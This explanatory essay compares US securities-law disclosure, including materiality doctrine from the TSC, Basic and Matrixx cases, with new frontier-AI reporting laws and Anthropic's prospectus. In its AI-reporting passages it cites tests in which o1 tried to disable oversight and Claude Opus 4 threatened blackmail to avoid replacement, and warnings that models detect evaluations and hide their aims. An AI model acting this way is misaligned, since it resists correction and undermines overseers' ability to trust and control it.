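# Securities-Law Disclosure as a Template for Reporting AI Capabilities

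## What securities disclosure does and why it is compared with AI reporting

Securities disclosure law requires a company that sells shares or bonds to the public to publish the facts investors need to judge those securities. In the United States, it is based on two statutes, passed in 1933 and 1934. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have placed a comparable duty on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They must report what their models can do and what harm could result, partly to the public and partly to officials in confidence. The drafters of these newer laws faced questions that securities lawyers had argued over for ninety years: which facts are important enough to report, how soon, to whom, and what a company may keep from its rivals.

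### The better-informed seller

A company knows more about itself than investors do, which economists call information asymmetry. *Information asymmetry, corporate disclosure, and the capital markets* (Healy and Palepu, 2001) traces two problems to it. The first arises before investors pay. Suppose half the companies seeking money are worth $100 a share and half are worth $20, and buyers cannot tell them apart. Buyers will offer about $60. The weak companies will accept, but the strong ones would lose $40 a share and may decide not to sell. A strong company could announce that it is strong, but a weak one can make the same announcement, so the claim is credible only if somebody punishes lies. The second problem arises after the sale, when managers hold the investors' money and investors see only what the managers choose to show.

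Congress took up the problem after the stock market crash of October 1929. Roosevelt (1933), in *Message to Congress on Federal Supervision of Investment Securities*, asked for a law that would put the burden of telling the whole truth on the seller, adding "let the seller also beware" to the old rule of "buyer beware." He also insisted that the government should not approve a security or vouch for its value.

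That bargain still shapes the system. The Securities Act of 1933 applies when securities are sold. A company that wants to offer them to the public must register the offering, and the main document is the prospectus, which describes the business, its management and the security, and includes financial statements certified by independent accountants. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces both statutes, may examine the filing for compliance but does not judge whether the investment is good. The SEC says the information lets "investors, not the government" make that judgment. Some offerings are exempt from registration, including private sales to a limited number of people or institutions, so a company can raise a great deal of money without writing a prospectus.

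The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and made disclosure continuous. It applies to a company that lists its shares on a US exchange. It also catches some companies that do not: according to the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), a guide for businesses, the duty begins once a company has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who are not "accredited", meaning roughly wealthy or professional investors. Such a company, an issuer in the language of the law, files three kinds of report:

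- Form 10-K, once a year, with a full account of the business and audited financial statements.
- Form 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters, with unaudited figures.
- Form 8-K, an event report, when something on a set list happens, such as a change of control, a major contract or the departure of a director.

The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the financial statements and certain other information in the annual and quarterly reports. The company files these reports in EDGAR, a public database where anyone can read them immediately.

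Both statutes also ban fraud. The ban covers false statements and misleading omissions, but only about material facts, which the SEC paraphrases as facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Investors who lose money can sue, but they must prove that the disclosure was false or incomplete about a material fact.

### What AI developers report now

An AI developer has the same kind of information advantage over outsiders, because it ran the training, holds the test results, and can watch how customers use the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes what other industries did with such an advantage when no law required them to share what they knew. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. Tobacco companies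 confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, then paid for campaigns to cast doubt on the harm.

These cases were chosen because they ended badly, and AI developers have not behaved quite the same way. Some have published alarming findings about their own products without any legal duty to do so. OpenAI reported that its o1 model tried to disable the oversight mechanism 5 percent of the time in a test where it was led to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal. But voluntary disclosure was uneven. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that scored 14 major developers on their openness in 2024. The average scores were 47 percent for information about risks, 31 percent for the measures taken against them, and 15 percent for the effects of models once in use. Those scores predate the laws described below.

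Capability disclosure is a developer's report, to the public or to a government, of what an AI model can do, especially anything that could cause serious harm. The most familiar form is the system card, which the developer publishes when it releases a model. A card typically reports the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and describes the model's known weaknesses and safeguards. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they use such evidence to argue how much danger remains. These reports may cover models that only the company's own staff use. Developers submit other reports to governments in confidence. Nobody certifies a system card the way accountants certify a balance sheet. The developer usually picks the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results, though it may include findings from outside evaluators.

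### From proposals to statutes

The idea of making this reporting systematic predates the statutes. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, named finance, along with healthcare and aviation, as an industry with long practice in such disclosure. They proposed a scheme for AI that does not include the general public among its recipients. Details of training runs, such as the model's architecture, computing power and data, would go only to government, because competitors could profit from them. Evidence of dangerous capabilities, safety test results, and reports of accidents and near misses would go to government, independent experts, and other developers that contributed reports of their own.

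Kolt and colleagues conceded that the two classes of information are hard to separate. A technique for making a model behave well, for example, is both a safety measure and a commercial asset. They also left open whether a developer should report at a fixed time before release or when a model crosses some threshold of ability. They borrowed more directly from finance on enforcement, suggesting safe harbors (rules that shield a company from liability for what it reports) modeled on those in financial and environmental law, with penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, and two of his co-authors were employed there. The scheme therefore reflects what people close to a large developer thought workable, so its protection of trade secrets is unsurprising.

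The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, put more weight on public disclosure than Kolt and colleagues, who had favoured sending information to officials and specialists. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill, SB 1047. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers publish what they know and outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers check it. It argued that policy should often put public disclosure first, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm and governments have few people to look for it. Commercially sensitive material could go to government alone.

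Much of this is now law in the states rather than at the federal level, where Kolt and colleagues first saw it taking shape. When they wrote, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but states adopted its threshold.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Covered developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year are classed as "large frontier developers". Every covered developer must publish a basic transparency report with a new model. Large developers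 must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, publish a safety framework, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. The statute protects whistleblowers, as the California Report had urged. It does not require developers to hire outside evaluators, but large developers must disclose the extent to which they used them.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended in 2026, it uses California's measures of computing power and revenue, and its main duties apply to large frontier developers. It creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator.

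The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Companies have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the main duties as evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, and reporting serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body in charge. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can comply. Companies that sign it agree to send the AI Office a detailed report on each of their models with systemic risk, so the fullest European account of a model's capabilities goes to a regulator and not to the public.

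These laws apply whether or not a developer sells shares. A private company that crosses the computing threshold can owe capability reports but no 10-K. Alphabet and Meta, which are publicly traded, owe both. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn such companies that investors' lawyers will compare the two sets of documents. Their outline of the RAISE Act also shows that its parts closely match those of securities law.

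| Securities law | RAISE Act | Who reads the AI report |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus, at the sale | Transparency report, at or before deployment; a system card can serve | The public |
| Annual and quarterly reports | Safety framework, reviewed every year | The public |
| | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | The regulator, in confidence |
| Form 8-K, after a listed event | Report of a critical safety incident | The regulator |
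| Ban on fraud | Ban on materially false or misleading statements | |

The similarity ends in the right-hand column. An issuer's quarterly and event reports are available to everyone at the same time, but under the RAISE Act, information reported between releases goes mostly to officials.

### Three differences that decide what transfers

Part of the reason is who the law protects. An investor reads a filing to decide whether to buy, hold or sell, and can always avoid the investment. People can't avoid a widely used AI model in the same way, a point Bommasani and colleagues make when they contrast AI with cigarettes and seat belts, where a person's own choices remove much of the risk. Filings also protect investors who never read them, because the share price falls once professional traders have read bad news, and the next buyer pays less. System cards have no similar price mechanism to protect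 the public. Someone has to read the card, understand the test results and act on them, and for most of the dangers in question that has to be a government or a specialist. This is a fair argument for the confidential channels that Kolt and colleagues proposed, but also a reason to worry about them, since the value of a report that only one office sees is limited by that office's staff and competence.

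The harms also differ in kind. A court can order a company to repay a buyer who lost money because of a false prospectus, but damages cannot undo an epidemic. Reports about AI therefore have to arrive before anything has gone wrong, which is why Kolt and colleagues asked for reports of near misses and of evidence of a dangerous ability, even when no incident has occurred. Roosevelt's bargain also fits AI less well. Under securities law, a company that discloses everything may sell a terrible share to anyone who still wants it. Few people would accept that a developer may release a model that can guide someone in making a pathogen as long as it discloses this in the system card. Yet SB 53 comes close to the older bargain, since it gives no official the power to halt a release because of what the developer reports.

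Disclosures also reach unintended readers. When a competitor learns something from an issuer's filing, the issuer bears a proprietary cost, meaning lost profit, and securities law addresses this by letting companies redact certain passages. A capability report may also interest foreign governments and criminals, who want different information from it than a competitor does. Training methods are valuable to a competitor, while working instructions for an attack have little commercial value but could do enormous damage, so a rule that protects only trade secrets would leave those instructions in the published text. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers can publish what competitors already know without losing much commercially, and can describe risks in general terms without endangering security, especially where other models have already shown them. That is sensible for most of what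 a system card contains, but it helps least with a model that is the first to have some dangerous ability, because a rival state can learn that the ability is possible just from reading that the model has it.

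## How securities law decides what is important enough to disclose

A large company generates far more information than any investor could read, so American securities law uses a test called materiality to pick out the facts that matter. The test's current meaning comes mostly from three Supreme Court decisions about misleading statements and a bulletin in which the SEC's staff applied the test to accounting errors.

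### How important a fact must be

The first decision concerned a takeover. In February 1969 National Industries bought 34 percent of TSC Industries from its founder and his family, and five National nominees soon joined TSC's ten-member board. That October the board, with National's nominees abstaining, approved a plan to liquidate TSC and sell all its assets to National. TSC's shareholders would receive National shares and warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price. The two companies explained the plan in a joint proxy statement, the document that shareholders receive before a vote. A TSC shareholder, Northway, sued, arguing that the statement left out important facts.

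An appeals court sided with Northway on several of the omissions without a trial. It defined a material fact as any fact that a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that definition as too low a bar, since almost anything might be important. Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that managers who feared being sued over small omissions could "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information," which would make useful information harder to find.

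The Court replaced "might" with "would" in its own test, which requires a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the omitted fact important in deciding how to vote. Northway had to show that the fact would probably have carried real weight in that shareholder's thinking or, as the Court also put it, would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. It did not have to show that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. Because the shareholder in the test is hypothetical, it doesn't matter whether a particular plaintiff never reads proxy statements or has an unusual interest in some detail.

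The Court decided part of Northway's case by looking at the total mix of information. The proxy statement for TSC's sale to National did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. But it prominently reported National's 34 percent stake, its five nominees on the board, and the jobs those nominees held at National. A shareholder who had read all that already knew that National had influence over TSC, so the Court could not say that the chairmanship obviously added anything important. The Court noted that the proxy statement would unquestionably have been materially misleading if the companies had left out the stake and the five nominees.

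The dispute about price was harder to decide. The proxy statement reported that an investment bank considered the terms fair, partly because TSC's shareholders would receive a "substantial premium" over the market price. At the prices printed in the statement, a TSC common share worth $13.25 would be exchanged for National securities worth $16.19, a premium of 22 percent. The statement did not mention a later letter in which the bank valued each warrant at about $3.50 instead of its market price of $5.25. Shareholders would receive one and a half warrants for each common share, so the lower value cut the premium to 31 cents, or about 2 percent.

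The appeals court thought this was damning. The companies replied that TSC's share price had already risen because investors had heard about the deal. The package gave a 14 percent premium over prices from early October, when the two sides set the terms, even with the cheaper warrants. The Supreme Court left for trial whether the document would have led shareholders to the higher figure and whether the gap between the two figures was material. The Court said that deciding what a reasonable shareholder would infer from a set of facts requires "delicate assessments," which it wanted juries, or judges sitting as fact-finders, to make. A judge may settle materiality without a trial only when reasonable people could not disagree about it.

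### Events that may never happen

An event's importance is harder to judge when the event may never happen. Basic Incorporated made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, and Combustion Engineering had been interested in buying it since the mid-1960s but held back because of antitrust law. That obstacle eased in 1976. That September, Combustion's representatives began meeting and calling Basic's directors and officers about a merger, and a Combustion planning document from October listed the objective "Acquire Basic Inc. $30 million."

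Over the next two years, investors traded Basic's shares heavily and pushed up the price, while Basic denied three times that it had anything to report. In October 1977, its president told a newspaper that the company was not negotiating a merger. In September 1978, answering an inquiry from the New York Stock Exchange, Basic said it knew of no development that would explain the trading, and it repeated this to shareholders in November. Six weeks later, the board endorsed Combustion's offer of $46 a share. People who had sold their shares after the first denial sued because they believed the denials had kept the price down.

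Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides have agreed in principle on the deal's price and structure. Lawyers had offered three justifications for such a line: early talks often collapse, so news of them could give investors false hope; secrecy helps companies negotiate; and managers need a clear rule. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected all three in *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988). It answered the first by quoting an appeals court's remark that the argument "assumes that investors are nitwits" who cannot understand that mergers are risky. On the second, it reasoned that the need for secrecy might justify letting a company stay silent but does not affect how much the talks matter to someone deciding whether to sell. On the third, it reasoned that a clear rule is easier to follow, but any single event chosen as the dividing line would leave out some important talks or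 include some unimportant ones.

The appeals court had gone to the other extreme, holding that even insignificant talks become material once a company denies that they exist, because the talks make the denial false. The Supreme Court also rejected this rule, since a false denial does not make trivial talks important. The Los Angeles Times (1988) described the ruling as an apparent midpoint between making companies reveal their merger talks and letting them deny everything until the last day. All six justices who took part agreed on materiality, although two dissented on another issue.

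For mergers, the Court adopted a balancing test that an appeals court had set out twenty years earlier in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, a case against a mining company. The fact-finder weighs how likely the event is against how large it would be for the company. Evidence of likelihood includes board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers, and negotiations between the principals. Evidence of size includes the size of the two companies and how far the offer might exceed the market price. The justices sent Basic's case back to the lower courts to apply the test, without deciding whether its merger talks were material.

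### The balance in numbers

Suppose a hypothetical company's shares trade at $20 and its managers know two things that investors do not. A buyer is considering an offer of $35 a share, and there is a 10 percent chance of a deal. If the talks fail, they will not affect the value of the shares. A customer has also canceled a contract, which will certainly reduce the value of each share by 30 cents. Multiplying each effect by its probability gives the expected change in value.

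| Undisclosed fact | Probability | Change per share if it happens | Expected change per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger at $35 | 10% | +$15.00 | +$1.50 |
| Lost contract | 100% | −$0.30 | −$0.30 |

The merger will probably never happen, but it counts five times as much as the certain loss. The two would count equally if the chance of a deal fell to 2 percent. This result fits an argument by Judge Henry Friendly that the Supreme Court endorsed in *Basic*. He wrote that being bought out is the most important event in a small company's life because it ends the company, so merger talks can become material earlier than talks about lesser deals, even though many merger talks fail.

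Courts do not perform this calculation, mostly because nobody knows that the chance is 10 percent. One director might honestly have put it at 5 percent and another at 20, which would make the expected gain 75 cents or $3. The Court therefore pointed to evidence a jury can examine, such as whether the board had hired bankers. The law also sets no figure above which an expected change becomes material. In *Basic* the Court cited a 1977 SEC advisory committee's conclusion that materiality cannot be translated into a numerical formula.

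A single number also leaves out the context that the total mix is meant to include. If newspapers have already reported the merger talks, the share price may reflect them, and an official announcement would give investors little new information. The 30-cent loss could matter more than its size suggests if the customer left because the company's product had stopped working, since other customers might leave too. So the balance explains why an unlikely event can be material, but it isn't enough to decide a close case.

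### Weak evidence of a serious problem

Basic's managers were uncertain about the future, while the managers of Matrixx Initiatives were uncertain whether their main product was already injuring people. That product, a cold remedy called Zicam, accounted for about 70 percent of the company's revenue, according to a case summary on Mondaq, a legal news site. Shareholders alleged that doctors had contacted the company about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and that a researcher, Dr. Jafek, had presented his findings to a medical society. They also alleged that nine people had filed four lawsuits by early February 2004. The courts had to assume these claims were true at that stage of the case.

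In October 2003, after learning of Jafek's study, the company told investors it had "very strong momentum" and forecast revenue growth of more than 50 percent, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). It later raised the forecast to 80 percent. It also publicly dismissed the reports of smell loss, although it had evidence of a biological link and had done no studies to disprove one, according to the Wisconsin Law Journal's summary of the case (2011). On February 6, 2004, the share price fell from $13.05 to $9.94, a drop of almost a quarter.

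Matrixx asked the Court to treat reports of harm as material only if they were statistically significant, which roughly means that chance alone would be unlikely to produce so many. According to The National Law Review's summary, Matrixx argued that without this cutoff, companies would feel pressed to publish every complaint they received, and investors could not tell which ones mattered. The Court had raised the same concern about trivial information in *TSC*, and Matrixx used it to defend a bright-line rule.

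The justices rejected the cutoff 9–0. Medical experts and regulators often act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, and the Court reasoned that investors sometimes would too. A regulator's warning about Zicam could have destroyed most of Matrixx's business. The Court did not make every complaint material, however. Someone who falls ill after taking a cold remedy may have fallen ill anyway, so the number of reports alone proves little. Materiality depends on the "source, content, and context of the reports," according to the Court's opinion as quoted in *Supreme Court Decides Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*, by the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels.

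The ruling let the lawsuit go ahead but did not establish that Zicam damaged anyone's sense of smell. Its treatment of evidence matters beyond medicine, including for AI models, where early signs of danger may also be too few for a statistical test. A company that waits for statistical proof may keep investors uninformed while the risk is still in doubt, which is when they would most like to know. The drawback is that managers must judge weak evidence as it arrives, knowing that a court may later judge it differently.

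### Small errors in the accounts

Many companies and auditors had their own shortcut, treating an error of less than 5 percent as immaterial unless something egregious had occurred, such as senior managers stealing from the company. The SEC's staff criticized this practice in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99*, issued in August 1999. The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a Commission rule.

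In the SEC staff's example, a company's errors together overstated its net income by 4 percent and its earnings per share by two cents. Because no item was wrong by more than 5 percent, the managers and the auditor decided they could leave the figures uncorrected. The staff disagreed, saying that a percentage may serve as a first step, but that they must then consider how the error affects investors' view of the company. If two cents is a 4 percent overstatement, the company earned 50 cents a share and reported 52. If we add the assumption that analysts expected 51 cents, the error would make the company appear to have beaten their forecast when it had missed it.

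The staff listed circumstances that can make a small error material, and in each one the error's effect matters more to an investor than its size. They include hiding a failure to meet analysts' expectations, turning a loss into a profit, masking a change in a trend, and concealing an illegal transaction. An error may also matter because it lets the company appear to comply with the terms of a loan or helps managers qualify for bonuses.

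The staff also asked companies to consider how precisely they could measure an item. An invoice has a known amount, so an error in recording it is hard to excuse, but the eventual cost of a lawsuit is an estimate, so a larger deviation may be tolerable. Companies must look at errors separately and together, because several small ones can add up to a misleading total. Managers who deliberately adjust earnings slightly should not assume that the change is immaterial. They presumably made it because they thought investors would care, which is evidence that investors would.

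The staff considered an expected price movement relevant to whether an error is material when managers had good reason to predict one, for example because the shares had moved sharply on similar news before. But it called market reaction by itself "too blunt an instrument" to decide materiality, and an error can be material even if managers expect the price not to move.

### A material fact can still stay secret

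A company does not have to disclose every material fact it knows. Materiality describes how important a fact is, but a separate rule has to require its disclosure. That rule may be an item on an SEC form or the ban on misleading statements. Under the ban, a company that speaks on a subject must add whatever facts are needed to keep its statements from misleading.

In a footnote to *Basic*, the Court explained that silence is not misleading unless the company has a duty to speak, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. So Basic could have declined to discuss its merger talks without committing this kind of fraud, even if they were material. It faced liability because it denied them. In *Matrixx*, the Court said that companies can limit what they must disclose under the fraud rule by limiting what they say, a passage that a federal appeals court quoted later that year in *Hill v.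 Gozani* (2011). If Matrixx had made no forecasts and never discussed Zicam's safety, the shareholders would have needed another rule that required it to reveal the complaints.

This gives companies a reason to say less, although investors may read meaning into silence, especially when a company usually denies false rumors. Half-truths are riskier than silence, and courts punish them, though Langevoort (2025), in *Half-Truths in Corporate Disclosure*, calls the doctrine "woefully undertheorized and widely misunderstood." Defining important information and banning lies about it does not require anyone to report it, so rules modeled on securities law would need a separate duty to report.

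### The dispute over the test

Defenders of the materiality test value its flexibility. A fixed line encourages companies to stay just within it, as the 4 percent error shows, and the rule Basic wanted for mergers would have let a company lie about its talks until it agreed on a price. The test has also lasted. Thomson Reuters (2024) reported that experts who spoke to the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee on the staff bulletin's 25th anniversary thought both the Supreme Court's approach and the bulletin had fared well. One of them, Lynn Turner, was the bulletin's architect, so his approval is weaker evidence than an outsider's.

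Critics find the test unpredictable, and courts have disagreed about it. In *TSC*, the appeals court thought some omissions were so plainly important that they needed no trial, but the Supreme Court disagreed on the same facts. In *Basic*, the trial court and the appeals court used two different tests, and the Supreme Court rejected both. A manager with an afternoon to decide will struggle with a question that judges disagree on after months of study. Companies also sometimes use the test's flexibility to argue that an error well above 5 percent of earnings is immaterial because earnings were unusually low that year, and the SEC's staff generally defers to such judgments.

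Unpredictability may also lead companies to disclose too much, the problem the Court set out to avoid in *TSC*. A lawyer who can't tell whether a fact is material will usually advise the company to include it, since an unnecessary paragraph does little harm and an omission can lead to a lawsuit. A clear line would reduce that pressure but would miss some important facts. The staff bulletin probably offers the better compromise, which is to start with a numerical threshold and then explain why the facts do or do not justify departing from it.

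People also disagree about what investors are entitled to care about. In January 2026 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, opened a review of Regulation S-K, which sets out most of what companies must disclose outside their financial statements, and invited public comments until April. He said he wanted to draw out material information and stop requiring companies to publish what is immaterial. Some people want the SEC to go further and limit disclosure to facts that bear on an investor's financial return. Revising Regulation S-K would change what the SEC's forms require, but courts would still apply the test from *TSC* and *Basic* in fraud cases.

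The narrower view has a reasonable case because financial return is the one interest that nearly all investors share. They also have many political and social aims, and a company that tried to disclose everything relevant to those aims would produce the avalanche of information that Marshall warned about. But the Court wrote the *TSC* test for shareholders deciding how to vote, and it did not limit their reasons to financial ones. In its 1999 bulletin, the SEC's staff expressly left open whether events may be material to investors for non-financial reasons.

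Safety information and financial information are also hard to separate in practice. Reports that Matrixx's cold remedy damaged people's sense of smell were about health, but they also threatened a product that brought in most of the company's revenue. Many dangers affect investors this way, through lawsuits and lost sales. A test limited to financial return would cover those dangers but miss a serious harm to outsiders that the company never has to pay for.

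## Whose judgment should decide when an AI capability is important

Until 2026 it was hard to see what a company whose main business is frontier AI would disclose under a test based on what matters to investors. Alphabet and Meta had long been listed, but AI models are only part of what they sell, and the specialist developers were private. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on November 19. OpenAI was still private then but was reportedly considering a listing in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

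### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its Form S-1, the registration document that contains the prospectus. It published the filing on October 26. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that 93 of the 335 pages described risk factors, which are things that could reduce the value of the shares. SpaceX had used 38 pages for its risk factors.

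Many of the risks Anthropic lists are ordinary, such as running short of computing power or losing one of the few customers that bring in much of its revenue. The unusual ones concern its models, which Anthropic said could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found two admissions about testing in a version of the filing they saw in September. Models may detect that they are being evaluated, which limits what the evaluation can prove. They also sometimes acquire abilities during training that the company may not discover until after release, once those abilities have caused a serious incident.

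Anthropic also said that its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that misaligned behavior, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses "into the training of future models." The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline." According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company conceded that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly.

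Investors also have a direct interest in automated research because it is Anthropic's business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the core of that plan to be "closing the loop," or having AI improve AI. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

These are serious disclosures to make to potential investors, but they describe what models might do, and none of the passages these reporters quoted contains a test result. The company's financial disclosures are far more exact. A November 2 amendment listed third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion and purchase and lease commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

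Anthropic publishes the measurements in its system cards. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it included the results of a staged test in which the model read emails hinting that a newer model would soon replace it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reported that in 84 percent of runs the model threatened to leak private information about the engineer responsible. In another test, the model raised participants' success rate on bioweapons-related planning tasks 2.5-fold.

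In the S-1, Anthropic told investors that future models could show "behavior resembling blackmail." According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company was not alleging that Claude behaves this way now. That is consistent with the system card, whose 84 percent figure came from a simulated threat and not from ordinary use. But the system card reports how often the behavior occurred and under what conditions, while the risk factors state only that it is possible. The S-1 is also less specific about internal deployment. Anthropic refers to "our models" as a group, whereas a risk report can assess a single system that only the company's staff use.

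The investor's test probably explains much of the difference. A blackmail rate from a staged test would not change most people's estimate of a share's value. A general warning is also harder to challenge in court than a precise claim.

Readers disagreed about how candid the result was. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told CNBC that he hadn't seen such a disclosure before and that his staff was reviewing it (Asianet Newsable, *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Says SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI*). Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice to sound like a normal company. Both may be right, because the warning is extraordinary for a prospectus but mild compared with the 10 to 25 percent chance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given to AI destroying humanity.

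### Investors' losses and everyone else's

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects instead that the prospectus discusses lost jobs, rogue AI agents and catastrophe only "as they might become a cost to Anthropic." The prospectus even lists Anthropic's frank public statements about AI risk as a risk, because they could help people who sue the company. He wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement," covering the harm its products could do to everyone else.

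He bases this argument on the law that governs Anthropic. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests against the public's. Delaware, where it is incorporated, requires it to report periodically on how it has served "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct." So one branch of company law already uses "materially" to describe effects on people other than shareholders.

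To show what the prospectus left out, Chakravorti compared it with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with Oxfam. In the prospectus he found one passing mention of people relying too heavily on AI and none of workers losing their skills. But some of his examples are weak. He cites a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly accused people and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic text. Neither harm came from Anthropic's models, and no company can give a useful account of everything that has gone wrong in its industry.

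The reply to Chakravorti is that a prospectus exists to warn investors. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told the Associated Press that companies going public have to set out "very clearly" what buyers of their shares risk. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. On this view, Anthropic did its job, and anyone who wants a public risk statement should ask a legislature for one.

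That is a good defense of the document, but it leaves out the public's costs. Anthropic warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. At the offer price, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, and shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage to other people, shareholders would bear at most $1.1 trillion even if every claim succeeded, and other people would bear at least $3.9 trillion. Chakravorti argues that the public's costs may eventually come back to shareholders, but his second document is still needed to cover the costs that never do.

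### The case for keeping the investor's test

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, make the strongest argument for leaving the judgment with investors. They see AI as a commercial technology whose harms come largely from commercial pressure. Social media, in their account, began as a way to keep in touch with friends, and the need to make money turned it into a way to hold people's attention. Disclosure acts on that pressure directly, because once investors can see how a company manages AI, careful companies should pay less for capital and careless ones more. Materiality is also a standard that courts and boards already understand and the SEC enforces.

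Strauss and colleagues want companies to report material effects, and they object to rules based on "abstract" capabilities or on technical thresholds, which they consider arbitrary. A company would have to report a change to a model only if it meaningfully affected operations, customers, compliance or financial results. Their examples include a model that misprices loans and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on.

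To find out what companies report now, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related Form 8-Ks that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. A language model sorted the filings with enough text by tone, classing 4,952 (about two-thirds) as positive, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Most filings concerned business deals or financial results, and safety rarely came up. Companies reported most of AI's effects under Item 8.01, a voluntary category for events that fit nowhere else, which they read as a sign of confusion about where such events belong. The largest companies made few of these filings, with 14 from Amazon and between 9 and 12 each from Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet.

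The data cover only what companies chose to announce. Nobody has a list of the AI failures at those 1,741 companies, so the shortage of bad news could mean that they hid failures or that they had few. The evidence from lawsuits is thin too. Investors brought 7 class actions over statements about AI in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the first part of 2025. This is an increase, but not the "near exponential" one that Strauss and colleagues describe.

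Strauss and colleagues propose a five-part remedy. The SEC would explain in guidance which AI events are material, add an AI item to Form 8-K modeled on its 2023 rule for cyber incidents, add a section on AI to the annual report, and prosecute companies that mislead investors. The fifth part concerns private companies. The JOBS Act of 2012 made it easier to raise large sums without becoming a reporting company, and a fund that pools many investors' money can count as a single shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the fund's investors individually and require a company to register once it had raised, for example, $1 billion privately. A year after they wrote, Anthropic listed without any such change, while OpenAI had not listed. The test of what matters to investors still applies to a developer only if the developer raises money in a way that securities law covers.

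A more basic difficulty is timing. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help a novice terrorist make a much more destructive weapon, as TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* reported. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards. The proposed guidance treats an important change to safeguards as a possible incident, so the change might have qualified. But the test result behind it, which a health department would have wanted to know, had not yet affected customers or earnings. In this respect the proposed trigger is narrower than the Supreme Court's test in *Basic*, under which an event can be important before it happens.

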